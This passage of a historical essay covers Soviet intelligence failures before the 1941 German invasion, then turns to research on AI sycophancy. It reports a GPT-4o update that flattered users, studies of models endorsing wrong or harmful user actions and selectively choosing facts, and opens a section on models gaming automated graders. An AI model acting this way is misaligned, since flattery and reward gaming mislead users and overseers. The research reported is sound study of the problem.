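The quotation is poorly sourced, however. Bar-Joseph cites two books for it, Richard Overy's *Russia's War* and Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, in a footnote that also covers a remark of Zhukov's, so it is unclear which book supplied which quotation. The words are a translation of something Golikov said 24 years after the events, when Stalin was dead and convenient to blame. Fear was also a more sympathetic excuse than having been fooled by the Germans. In the same decade, Golikov gave Zhukov a different reason for holding back Sorge's reports, that Sorge might have been a double agent.

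On the other hand, an intelligence chief who confesses to falsifying his reports damages his own reputation, and Golikov certainly had reason to be afraid. According to Nagorski, when Golikov passed on a warning from his Prague station that Germany would attack in the second half of June, it came back with a note from Stalin in red ink: "English provocation! Investigate!"

Gavrilov tells a similar story with a different date. On 21 June, he writes, Stalin received a report that the attack would come the next day, called it an English provocation, and ordered his officials to find its author and punish him. These may be two accounts of a single note. Gavrilov took his from a 1990 article by Pyotr Ivashutin, who had run military intelligence for more than twenty years and wanted to show that it had reported accurately in 1941. But in both versions Stalin treated the warning as an offence and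 wanted the culprit found.

Meltyukhov makes the best case that Golikov was sincere. He argues that Golikov's evidence was contradictory, that reports of talks between Britain and Germany seemed to support his conclusion, and that his officers did their best without hindsight. The British Joint Intelligence Committee, whose members had no reason to fear Churchill, also thought in April that Germany would probably deal with Britain first. Another Weapons and Warfare article leaves open whether Golikov was sincere, saying of the March assessment that he "either accepted Stalin's view or at least pandered to it".

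The following weeks provide a rough test of whether Golikov had honestly misread the evidence in March. If he had, he should have become less confident as a lot of new evidence arrived. On 26 March the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported that the Romanian general staff had precise information that Germany would attack within two or three months. On 25 April Tupikov wrote from Berlin that Germany counted the Soviet Union among its enemies in the current war, and that the clash would certainly come within the year. Military Review criticizes Tupikov for failing to describe a single clear scenario, but he was right that war would come that year, even though he belonged to the same service as Golikov and saw less of the evidence.

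Golikov forwarded more and more alarming facts, but in May and on 1 June he still forecast that Germany would turn on Britain next. This suggests that he was trying to please Stalin, but he may have been honest and stubborn. Maisky, the ambassador in London, told Moscow what it wanted to hear and also believed it. He usually added sceptical comments when he sent British warnings to Moscow. On 20 June he cabled that he had argued with Cripps about the danger of war and even made fun of him, which looks like a frightened official trying to please Stalin. But Tomsinov quotes Maisky's diary from about the same time, in which he wrote that he did not really believe Hitler would attack, since invasions of Russia had always ended badly for the invader.

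Golikov may have been in the same position. A man who knows that one answer is dangerous has a strong incentive to believe the other, and the German deception gave Golikov plausible evidence for it. He could therefore have been influenced by both fear and honest agreement, and his 1965 confession may describe only one of them.

### Harnack, Schulze-Boysen and the report of 17 June

State security's most valuable agents in Berlin were two Germans who hated the Nazis. Arvid Harnack, code-named "Corsican", was an official in the economics ministry. Harro Schulze-Boysen, code-named "Starshina" ("sergeant-major"), was an air force officer in the air ministry. On 20 March, the same day as Golikov's report, Schulze-Boysen reported a 50 per cent chance that Germany would attack the Soviet Union and warned that it might all be a bluff. He had much less information than Golikov but described the uncertainty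 more honestly.

Gavrilov found that both agents passed on the false story of a German ultimatum, which also reached Moscow through the double agent Berlings. The two agents had presumably heard it from colleagues who believed it. Stalin and Molotov took the story very seriously because it fitted their hope of talking Hitler out of a war. They took the same agents' reports that Germany was about to attack much less seriously.

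On 17 June Merkulov sent Stalin a report from Berlin. According to Gavrilov, it said that Germany had finished preparing and could attack at any time. Stalin wrote on it, with an obscenity, that Merkulov could send his "source" on the German air force staff to his mother, and that the man was not a source but a spreader of disinformation. Gavrilov mentions the crude reaction without quoting it, and attributes the report to Corsican. The air force post fits Schulze-Boysen much better, and the two agents often reported together.

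Stalin also summoned Merkulov and his foreign intelligence chief, Fitin, to the Kremlin. Fitin's account of the meeting in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* comes from a memoir he wrote in 1970. Fitin owed his career to the purges. The party had sent about 800 educated communists for training, mostly to replace officers whom Stalin's police had removed. Fitin then joined the foreign department in October 1938 and was running it seven months later.

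Merkulov called Fitin in late on the night of 16 June and told him that Stalin expected them at one o'clock the next afternoon. He trusted the agent and was determined to defend the report. He also remembered thinking that if Stalin disliked something, any of them could end up "in quite an unenviable position".

Stalin nodded to the two men but did not offer them a seat. He paced, went over to a desk piled with reports, and said without raising his head that it seemed Germany was planning to attack the Soviet Union. They said nothing. Three days earlier the newspapers had printed the TASS statement that Germany was keeping to the pact, so agreeing with him would have meant contradicting the government in front of its leader.

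Stalin then asked what kind of man had sent the information. Fitin said that the agent was a German who shared their ideas, worked in the air ministry and was very well informed, and that there was no reason to doubt him. After a long pause Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

Fitin's account should be read with caution. He wrote it 29 years later for the fiftieth anniversary of Soviet foreign intelligence, an unlikely occasion for admitting the service's mistakes. He claimed that the message from Berlin named 22 June, but the report as Gavrilov describes it gave no date. Fitin may have confused it with the military intelligence telegram of 16 June, or he may have added the date in hindsight, as the Soviet press did for Sorge. However, he had no need to invent his own silence, which does not flatter him, and the note Stalin wrote confirms that Stalin dismissed the report as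 disinformation.

Stalin asked a good question about the agent and got a good answer. The agent was a German official, like Sorge's informants, so the suspicion of British provocation did not apply to him.

Stalin gave most weight to reassuring reports, but he should also have considered how risky each report was for the person who brought it. Suppose, for illustration, that a frightened intelligence chief warns his leader 15 times in 100 if an attack is coming and 5 times in 100 if it isn't, and otherwise reassures him. A warning is then strong evidence, because it is three times as likely if the danger is real. Reassurance is almost worthless as evidence, since he would offer it 85 times in 100 before an attack and 95 times in 100 when there was none.

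### How Stalin's reactions shaped the advice

After the meeting Fitin began to wonder whether his agent had made a mistake. He and Merkulov immediately drafted a telegram telling the Berlin station to verify the report, but Germany invaded before they got an answer.

It was sensible to check a report this important, but Stalin's officials checked reassuring reports less thoroughly. They passed Berlings's stories to Stalin and Molotov although nobody had established that he was honest. Stalin could, with a single word, make his intelligence chief doubt a man the chief had vouched for minutes earlier.

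State security kept reporting, though. On 18 June, a day after the obscene note, Merkulov told Stalin, Molotov and Beria that staff at the German embassy in Moscow were nervous and leaving in large numbers with their wives, children and luggage. The Presidential Library lists two more notes by his deputy on 20 June, one about German military plans and the other about a conversation in which the Italian and German ambassadors discussed evacuating their staff. Merkulov sent at least three on 21 June, with recordings of conversations that mentioned the coming war or the Soviet Union's lack of preparation for it.

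These notes show that Stalin's anger did not stop the bad news, though it may have changed how it was reported. On 18 June Merkulov wrote that war would begin within days "by the general conviction" of the German embassy's staff, without giving his own opinion. The later notes, judging by their titles, enclosed informants' reports and recordings. This may have been routine in a service with few analysts, but it was also the safest way to pass on a warning, because Stalin could call the embassy staff liars without calling Merkulov one. It also meant that nobody combined the reports for Stalin and told him plainly that Germany was about to attack.

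Unlike Merkulov, Golikov drew conclusions, and they were the ones Stalin liked. Merkulov's approach was more honest, but both men gave Stalin many accurate facts and no unwelcome judgements.

Stalin also influenced the advice he received by choosing who gave it. Suppose half the officials in a service are candid. Each time the service delivers bad news, the leader removes a third of the candid officials and replaces them with outsiders, half of whom are candid. After five rounds only a fifth of the service is candid, although nobody has changed his behaviour or been ordered to lie. The real effect was probably stronger, since the newcomers knew why the posts were vacant. Some candid officials remained, however. Fitin got his post through the purges and still told Stalin that the agent was reliable.

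People gave way to Stalin partly out of fear, but some also came to doubt their own judgment. Weapons and Warfare describes how Zhukov and Timoshenko could see that Germany was ready to invade, but assumed when Stalin disagreed that he had better information. This was reasonable, because Stalin received reports from all the services, while each of the others saw only some of them. Fitin left the Kremlin no longer sure of his own report, so his case, at least, doesn't fit Bar-Joseph's claim that the professionals were certain of war and yielded only because they feared for their lives.

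Stalin could take their deference as a sign that he was right. None of them could correct this by being accurate, because Stalin did not reward accuracy. Proskurov had foreseen in June 1940 that Germany would turn east, and was dead by the end of October 1941. Fitin kept his post throughout the war but fell into disgrace after it. Golikov, who had told Stalin that the warnings of a spring attack were disinformation, remained head of military intelligence until October 1941. Within three weeks of the invasion Stalin sent him to London to lead a military mission, and the following year gave him command of a front.

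## German deserters and the last night before the attack

By June 1941, Soviet border guards and port officials were reporting what they had seen themselves, including German aircraft photographing Soviet airfields and German ships leaving Riga with their cargo half unloaded. These sightings were harder for Stalin to dismiss than an agent's report, which he could reject by calling the agent a liar. On the evening before the invasion, German soldiers crossed the frontier to warn that the attack was hours away. Stalin responded that night, but late, and his order left commanders unsure whether they could shoot.

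### Aircraft over the border

From February 1941 specially equipped German aircraft regularly flew over the western Soviet Union, as far as Crimea, at up to 12,000 metres. Vasily Khristoforov describes the flights in *Первые дни войны по документам Центрального архива ФСБ России* ("The First Days of the War in Documents from the FSB Central Archive"). On 15 April a Soviet fighter forced one down near Rovno in western Ukraine. Its crew blew up the aircraft, but Soviet investigators recovered film, cameras and scraps of torn map. The Germans had photographed the railway station at Shepetovka and the area around Malin, 90 kilometres from Kiev, that day.

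The table gives three Soviet counts of such flights. They come, in order, from the government's April protest to Berlin, a 12 June report by Beria, and the border troops.

| Period in 1941 | German flights across the border | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March to 18 April | 80 | 3.5 |
| 1 May to 10 June | 91 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 21 June | 104 | 8.7 |

The flights became less frequent after April, which may have looked reassuring, and then roughly quadrupled in the last twelve days.

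Soviet troops mostly let German aircraft fly over Soviet territory. On 5 June a German reconnaissance aircraft crossed into Ukraine at 11.48 a.m., flew along the border in both directions and left forty minutes later. The border troops reported that nobody had fired at it. In the same report, they wrote that the Romanians had fired about a hundred machine-gun rounds at a Soviet aircraft that had not even crossed their border. Oleh Bazhan (2011) published this report, among others, in *Завтра була війна* ("Tomorrow There Was War").

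According to Kotkin, Stalin had a reason for this restraint besides his fear of provocation: he thought the Germans underestimated the Red Army and wanted them to see how big it was. This was a reasonable way to deter a government that was still undecided, but it provided a list of targets to one that had already decided to attack. In April Merkulov reported that German planners were giving top priority to the photographs from these flights. On the first morning of the war the Germans bombed 66 Soviet airfields.

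In April, Soviet border troops caught spies working for Hungary who had orders to retreat to Kiev behind the Red Army and wait there for the Germans. They later heard that a German general had told his Romanian guests at a ball in the Romanian town of Suceava on 2 June that the hour had come to recover Bessarabia and take Ukraine. Before dawn on 5 June, they watched up to a hundred light tanks and many medium ones drive towards the frontier. Between 16 and 18 June, Romanian soldiers fired several times towards Soviet border posts and patrols, and the Soviet side planned to protest.

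Not all of the evidence pointed to an attack. As late as 20 June the border troops were passing on a rumour that forces were leaving the Hungarian frontier by agreement with Moscow. Bazhan notes that most of the border troops' agents were local people with no access to important secrets.

### Ships, specialists and families

Germans were also leaving the Soviet Union. On 13 June Anastas Mikoyan, the trade commissar, told Stalin in a report listed by the Presidential Library that Germany would not be sending tankers to collect oil from Batumi on the Black Sea, citing circumstances beyond its control. A single cancelled shipment could have had an ordinary reason, but it was hard to square with Stalin's theory that the German army was on his border largely to extort more supplies, because Germany was turning down oil it could have had without a threat.

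On 18 June, state security reported that German embassy staff were sending their families home. The next day it added that employees of the Italian embassy and the Romanian and Hungarian missions were leaving urgently. On 21 June, the security police in Leningrad reported that a German firm was recalling its specialists by 22 June and that fighting would begin within days.

On 20 June the head of the port of Riga telephoned Mikoyan to report that all 25 German ships there were preparing to sail the next day without finishing loading or unloading. He asked whether to stop them. Stalin said to let them go, because Hitler could treat their detention as a reason for war. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Germans meanwhile held more than forty Soviet merchant ships in their ports, and the crew of one, the *Magnitogorsk*, sent an uncoded radio message that it could not leave Danzig.

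A government that is bluffing may send diplomats' families home to make its threat look serious, since it loses little by doing so, but it has less reason to abandon cargo. The German ships that abandoned cargo at Riga were probably the strongest evidence Stalin received in June that Germany was planning an attack rather than an ultimatum.

### Two deserters

Alfred Liskow was a furniture maker from Kolberg, on the Baltic coast, and a communist. In June 1941 he was serving in a German infantry division near Sokal, where the river Bug formed the border. At about nine in the evening of 21 June he swam across and surrendered to Soviet border guards. He told them the German army would attack at four in the morning.

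Liskow's warning took about three hours to reach Moscow. Around midnight Mikhail Kirponos, who commanded the Kiev Military District, reported it to the defence commissariat by telephone. By then Stalin had already approved an alert, and his office meeting had ended at eleven, according to the visitors' log that Tomsinov cites.

Liskow cannot have been the deserter whom Stalin discussed with his generals earlier that evening, although the two men are easily confused. The earlier deserter, described by Ziemke, was a German sergeant-major who had crossed several hours before. The generals entered Stalin's office with the sergeant-major's story at 8.50 p.m., about ten minutes before Liskow gave himself up. Zhukov also treated the two as separate men in his memoirs.

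The New York Review of Books states as fact that when a German deserter crossed the lines that night, Stalin ordered him shot. If the order concerned Liskow, nobody carried it out. Soviet newspapers printed his story within a week, and propagandists used his words in appeals to German soldiers. According to War History Online's *Hero to Traitor*, he joined the Comintern and accused its leaders of sympathising with the Nazis. The police arrested him in January 1942, cleared him that July and sent him to Siberia, where he disappeared.

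Stalin may have meant the sergeant-major, whose fate is unknown, or the invasion may have begun before his order could be carried out. The story may also be a later invention. It is believable because Stalin had already demanded that his officials find and punish whoever wrote another warning, but that is not evidence that it happened.

### The last Kremlin meeting

Stalin had begun to take precautions that afternoon. At about two o'clock he told the commander of the Moscow Military District to bring the capital's anti-aircraft defences to 75 per cent of full readiness. At five he ordered the city's party secretaries to stay at their posts. These steps suggest that he no longer thought an attack impossible. They were unlikely to provoke Germany, because Moscow was hundreds of miles from the border.

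Molotov arrived at 6.27 p.m. and a larger group at 7.05. At about the same time Gerhard Kegel, a Soviet spy in the German embassy, slipped out to tell his handler that the staff had orders to move into the building at once and that everyone there expected war that night. A courier took this report to Stalin at eight. At 8.15 Timoshenko and several others left, with nothing important decided.

Then Zhukov telephoned about the sergeant-major. Stalin called him and Timoshenko to the Kremlin, and they arrived with Marshal Budyonny, a deputy defence commissar. Stalin asked whether German generals might have sent the deserter to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko said they thought the deserter was telling the truth. Stalin asked what they should do. After a silence, Timoshenko proposed putting the troops along the western border on high alert, and he and Zhukov produced a draft order.

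This account comes largely from the generals themselves, though Zhukov admitted he was afraid. He recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might have left the building "to have coffee with Beria". The two men still contradicted Stalin about the deserter, and he gave way at least in part.

While they argued, Molotov met Schulenburg, the German ambassador, in his own office at 9.30. He protested about the flights and asked why embassy staff were leaving, why there was so much talk of war, and why Germany had not published the TASS statement. Schulenburg, who had just come from supervising the burning of secret papers, said the questions were justified but he couldn't answer them because his government told him nothing. If Stalin hoped to hear Germany's terms, this meeting was his last chance, but Germany still had none to offer.

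### The directive

Timoshenko and Zhukov left at 10.20 p.m. with what became known as Directive No. 1. It began with a warning that "a surprise attack by the Germans is possible during 22–23 June". Troops were to occupy the firing positions of the border fortifications secretly during the night, disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn, and bring all units to readiness. They were also to avoid any provocative action and take no further measures "without specific instructions".

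Historians disagree about how much of the directive was Stalin's. According to Ziemke, the generals had wanted to order the forward troops into their positions along the border, and Stalin substituted a weaker warning. Kotkin thinks Stalin accepted the generals' draft, and that they even managed to remove a line he had added telling commanders to meet the attacking Germans and try to settle the conflict. The directive did not call up any reservists and it forbade further steps, so Kotkin goes too far in calling it an order for full-scale mobilisation.

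A commander who received the directive knew he should man his guns, but not when he could fire them. He had no rule for telling a provocation from an invasion, and his superiors had spent weeks warning him about provocations. If he held his fire during an invasion, he might lose his division, but if he fired in response to a provocation, his own side might shoot him.

Most of the front-line units meant to receive the directive did not get it in time. German artillery opened fire at 3.15 a.m., apparently by German time, an hour behind Moscow's. That left about six hours to encipher the text, send it to the military districts, decipher it, and repeat the process down to the units on the border. Meanwhile the Germans were cutting communication lines. A German order of 20 May had assigned a company of 220 men, some of them in Soviet uniform, to seize or disable targets ahead of a single army.

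Some of the delay came from the commanders. Dmitry Pavlov, who led the Western Military District, spent the evening at an operetta in Minsk. When officers telephoned about German activity, he told them it had already been reported, and that "those at the top know better than us". He stayed at the show even after hearing that the Germans had removed the barbed wire on their side of the border.

At about three in the morning, the Baltic district's air force received orders to go to full readiness and take off at once. Khristoforov writes that the district commander cancelled them thirty minutes later because he suspected a German provocation. The district's aircraft were still on their airfields when the bombers arrived, and it lost 133 of them that day. This account comes from the criminal file on General Ionov, the district's air commander, who was explaining his own losses and had good reason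 to blame a superior. But it fits what other officers wrote for the General Staff in the early 1950s. The chief of staff of an army in Ukraine, for example, recalled that the Kiev district's commander forbade the covering troops to deploy even after the shelling had begun.

Stalin reacted in the same way. According to Warfare History Network, he first insisted that rogue German generals were behind the attack, and refused to order a counter-attack until he heard officially from Berlin. Schulenburg delivered the German note to Molotov at 5.30 a.m., so Stalin still believed the attack was a provocation more than an hour after the invasion started.

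### Kuznetsov's fleet

The navy went on alert sooner. Admiral Kuznetsov had raised it to the second-highest level of readiness on 19 June. At 11.35 p.m. on 21 June he ordered the highest, which he could do on his own authority because the navy had its own commissariat. German aircraft raided Sevastopol and the Baltic Fleet's bases the next morning, but the navy lost no ships that day.

It is unclear how much Kuznetsov knew about the discussion in the Kremlin. Kotkin places him in Stalin's office from 7.05 to 8.15 p.m., but Tomsinov identifies the Kuznetsov at that meeting as a party secretary from Leningrad. Either way, the admiral gave his order more than an hour after Timoshenko and Zhukov had left with theirs, and it still reached the ships in time.

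Anatoly Lifshits, interviewed by Centropa, recalled that Kuznetsov had seen what German aircraft did to a warship in Spain, and had arranged for a single broadcast word to bring the whole navy to readiness. The army had to encipher and decode long orders. Lifshits admired Kuznetsov and was repeating what he had learned in the service, but his explanation is convincing, because a commander who has agreed in advance what a signal means doesn't need to draft, argue over and encrypt instructions on the night.

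The comparison somewhat favours the navy, because the Germans attacked it with far less force. They sent some 1,250 aircraft across the border in the first wave, mainly against airfields, while observers in Ukraine counted only twelve returning from a raid on Sevastopol. The alert at Sevastopol may also have been incomplete. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, which gives no source for this, the bombers found the fleet by the light of the harbour lighthouse, and neither the port nor the city was blacked out.

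### What more warning could have changed

Khristoforov puts Soviet losses on the first day at 1,200 aircraft, 900 of them on the ground. Operation Barbarossa's *The Period 22nd June to 5th August 1941* gives 1,811, with 1,489 on the ground. On either count, at least three quarters of the lost aircraft were destroyed on the ground, so it seems that a few hours' notice would have saved most of them.

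A late warning would probably have saved fewer than that. *German Soviet air war 22 June 1941* follows one Soviet air division through the day and finds that the first strike surprised only one of its regiments. Another suffered its main losses in the fourth raid and a third in the fifth, when everyone knew the war had begun. Units that moved to reserve airfields did no better, because the Germans had photographed the area unopposed for months and knew where those airfields were.

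An extra day would have helped the army more. The directive could have reached the border units, and troops could have manned the fortifications and guarded their telephone lines against saboteurs. With a week, commanders could have moved the covering forces forward and brought back their artillery, most of which was away at training camps. The railways could have carried troops instead of the tens of thousands of people the police were deporting from the newly annexed territories.

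With a month's warning, the army could have called up many of the men its plans required, but it could not have trained new officers or replaced thousands of outdated tanks. Calling them up was also the riskiest way to use a warning, because it meant open mobilisation, which Stalin feared would start the war.

Stalin underestimated how much this time mattered. Kotkin writes that Stalin expected the Germans to need at least two weeks after the first shots to bring up their main force, so he thought he could mobilise once the fighting had started. When his spies reported that Germany had completed its preparations, he did not understand that this meant the main force would attack on the first day.

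Stalin could have taken many useful precautions without believing the warnings. Dispersing aircraft, bringing guns back from camp and agreeing on a short alarm signal would have taken little effort and threatened nobody. Suppose that leaving the aircraft in rows before an attack would do fifty times as much harm as dispersing them for nothing. Dispersing them would then make sense if the chance of an attack was above 2 per cent, and Stalin's orders to Moscow's air defences suggest that by 21 June he thought the chance was higher than that. The government did issue a decree on camouflaging aircraft, runways and hangars, but only on 20 June, two days before the German bombers attacked.

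## Experiments on AI systems that agree with their users

Golikov and Merkulov had good reason to fear Stalin. An AI advisor would not have risked losing its post or going to prison, but it might still have told him what he wanted to hear. Developers train AI systems partly on how people react to their answers, which tends to make the systems agreeable. Researchers have measured how agreeable they are and how this affects the people they advise.

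### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its ChatGPT assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem.

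OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several criteria, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes, so the buttons may be only part of the cause.

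OpenAI missed the problem before release because the check it found most persuasive also measured approval. The company gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update "due to the positive signals from the users", and admitted a week later that this had been the wrong call.

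OpenAI noticed its mistake within days because the model had a vast number of users, and many of them complained in public. A system built for one leader would have no other users to complain if he liked the flattery.

### How often AI systems take the user's side

GPT-4o's April version was an extreme case, but ordinary versions also agree too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three sets of prompts and counted how often each endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

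On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of the posts. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

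Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users 49 per cent more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, since 49 is about the average of the three figures and a relative increase over the forum's figure of zero cannot be calculated.

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that other ways of counting produced the same pattern. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, using a version of GPT-4o from before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

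### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people thought they were in the wrong, and read an answer that either backed them or did not. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to justify the user's behaviour or to condemn it.

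People who got the agreeable answers rated themselves as more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeable one.

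Participants nevertheless preferred the system that agreed with them. They rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. A developer who trained a system on such ratings would therefore raise its scores but make its advice worse.

In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the answer less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much, so a general distrust of machines would be a poor defence against flattery.

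The experiments had no neutral advisor because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. They therefore compare a chatbot that always backs the user with one that always condemns him. Some of the difference in results may come from the condemnation, and a candid advisor who sometimes agreed would probably produce results between the two.

### How a rational user becomes certain of a falsehood

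It is tempting to blame the users for being vain or careless. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, removed that explanation by simulating a user who reasons perfectly. She is an "ideal Bayesian", meaning that she updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She wants to know whether a claim is true, say that vaccines are safe, and starts undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

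1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact points towards the truth with a probability of 60 per cent and away from it with a probability of 40 per cent.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. Usually it picks one at random and reports it truthfully, but at a set rate it instead says whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, making it up if necessary.
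4. The user updates her belief, taking the report as an honest one.

If a user happens to say early on that vaccines are dangerous, a flattering reply from the chatbot makes her a little more likely to say it again, and the next flattering reply pushes her further in the same direction. This happens even though the chatbot has no view of its own and is not trying to persuade her.

Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99 per cent sure of a claim once the reports supporting it outnumber those opposing it by twelve. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each rate of flattery. When the chatbot never flattered, fewer than one conversation in a hundred ended with the user that sure of the falsehood. Even when it flattered in only one reply in ten, false certainty was significantly more common than with one that never flattered. When it always flattered,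 half the users became certain of the falsehood. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models give sycophantic answers 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

The user in these simulations starts with an open mind. Someone who already gave the falsehood an 80 per cent chance would need eight extra supporting reports to reach 99 per cent, rather than twelve.

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from lying, but it could still choose which true fact to report. False certainty became rarer but did not disappear. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, a chatbot that does not flatter gives her a fact that supports her 40 per cent of the time. One that always flatters does so 64 per cent of the time, because it fails only when both of the facts it can choose from contradict her. That is enough to keep pushing her towards the falsehood. With ten facts to choose from, it would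 find a supporting one more than 99 per cent of the time, so a chatbot drawing on a large intelligence file would hardly ever need to lie.

Warning the user also helped but did not solve the problem. In this version she knew how a flattering chatbot chose its replies, but not how often it flattered, so she had to estimate that along with the truth about vaccines. When the chatbot flattered in at least 60 per cent of its replies, she detected the flattery and learned to discount what it told her. At rates between 10 and 50 per cent, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. When the chatbot also had to stick to true facts, it misled the warned user more often than the lying chatbot did, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

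In the model, though, the risk to the warned user is small. Bayes' rule limits how often someone who understands her source can be badly misled, but it gives the unwarned user no such protection. A warned user who starts undecided will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery she thought possible.

Real people seem to use that defence badly. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions through long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept believing it.

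### A guessing game with an agreeable assistant

Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In a classic puzzle, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. Most people guess something like "numbers increasing by two", but the actual rule was only that all three numbers were even.

Participants guessed what the rule was and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed them another sequence that obeyed the real rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The assistant's instructions differed between groups.

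| How the assistant chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, whose assistant had orders to praise the participant's thinking, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

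GPT-5.1 with no special instructions had much the same effect as an assistant told to confirm every guess. Its users became slightly more confident, and about 94 per cent of them were wrong about the rule. People shown random sequences gave five times as many correct answers. They also became much less confident, which was useful because most of them never found the rule but at least learned that their guess was wrong.

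Examples chosen to contradict the user's guess helped only about half as much as random ones. An assistant that contradicts the user still chooses what to show him based on his opinion. If he guesses "increasing by two", it might offer 2, 8, 14. This refutes the guess, but the numbers still rise in equal steps, which may lead him to another wrong guess.

The puzzle took about five minutes and little was at stake. GPT-5.1 may also have treated each guess as a request for an example that fit it, which would be misplaced helpfulness rather than flattery. The effect on the user is the same either way, and a leader who gives his advisor a theory and asks for the relevant reports could easily get a similar response.

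### Questions, convictions and newer models

How much an AI system agrees also depends on how the user speaks to it. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers turned each question into ten statements that made or denied the same claim with different degrees of certainty. They put all 440 questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models then scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

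The models showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question. Sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, or between three and four points on the scale, when the user made a statement. It was lowest for plain assertions, higher for statements with "I believe", and highest for those with "I am convinced". The models also agreed more when the user spoke in the first person than when the prompt described what "the user" believed.

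The system agrees most when a leader is surest of himself, which is also when he would find it hardest to notice a mistake. A leader who wants an unbiased answer should ask whether an attack is coming without first saying what he thinks.

Dubois and colleagues then had the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewording, so the answering model never received the original statement. A head of state would benefit less from this, because his advisor could learn his opinions from his speeches, orders and earlier conversations.

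The study had some weaknesses. The two models that scored the answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among those being tested, and one consistently gave harsher scores than the other. UK AISI notes in its summary that the prompts were artificial, each conversation had a single turn, and the questions had no clearly correct answer. An invasion forecast differs from those questions because it has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet.

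Batista and Griffiths cite a study of factual questions in which models from seven families agreed with a user's stated wrong opinion 64 per cent of the time on average. In another study, on medical and mathematical questions, models abandoned a correct answer in about 15 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

It is unclear whether newer models are less sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o clearly more sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was slightly more sycophantic than GPT-5. This suggests that developers had made progress by late 2025, though newer models have since replaced all three. But according to the Russian magazine TechInsider, a Stanford study that tracked the known weaknesses of language models over the years found that their tendency to agree with users had grown worse. Two other weaknesses had also grown worse, while nearly half had disappeared, on average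 16 months after researchers first described them. Both findings may be true, since a model can flatter less on matters of taste and still give way more often on other questions.

### Models that side with their grader

Using an automated grader instead of people to score a model's work should remove the incentive to flatter anyone, but it can teach the model to pursue high scores instead of what its developers wanted.

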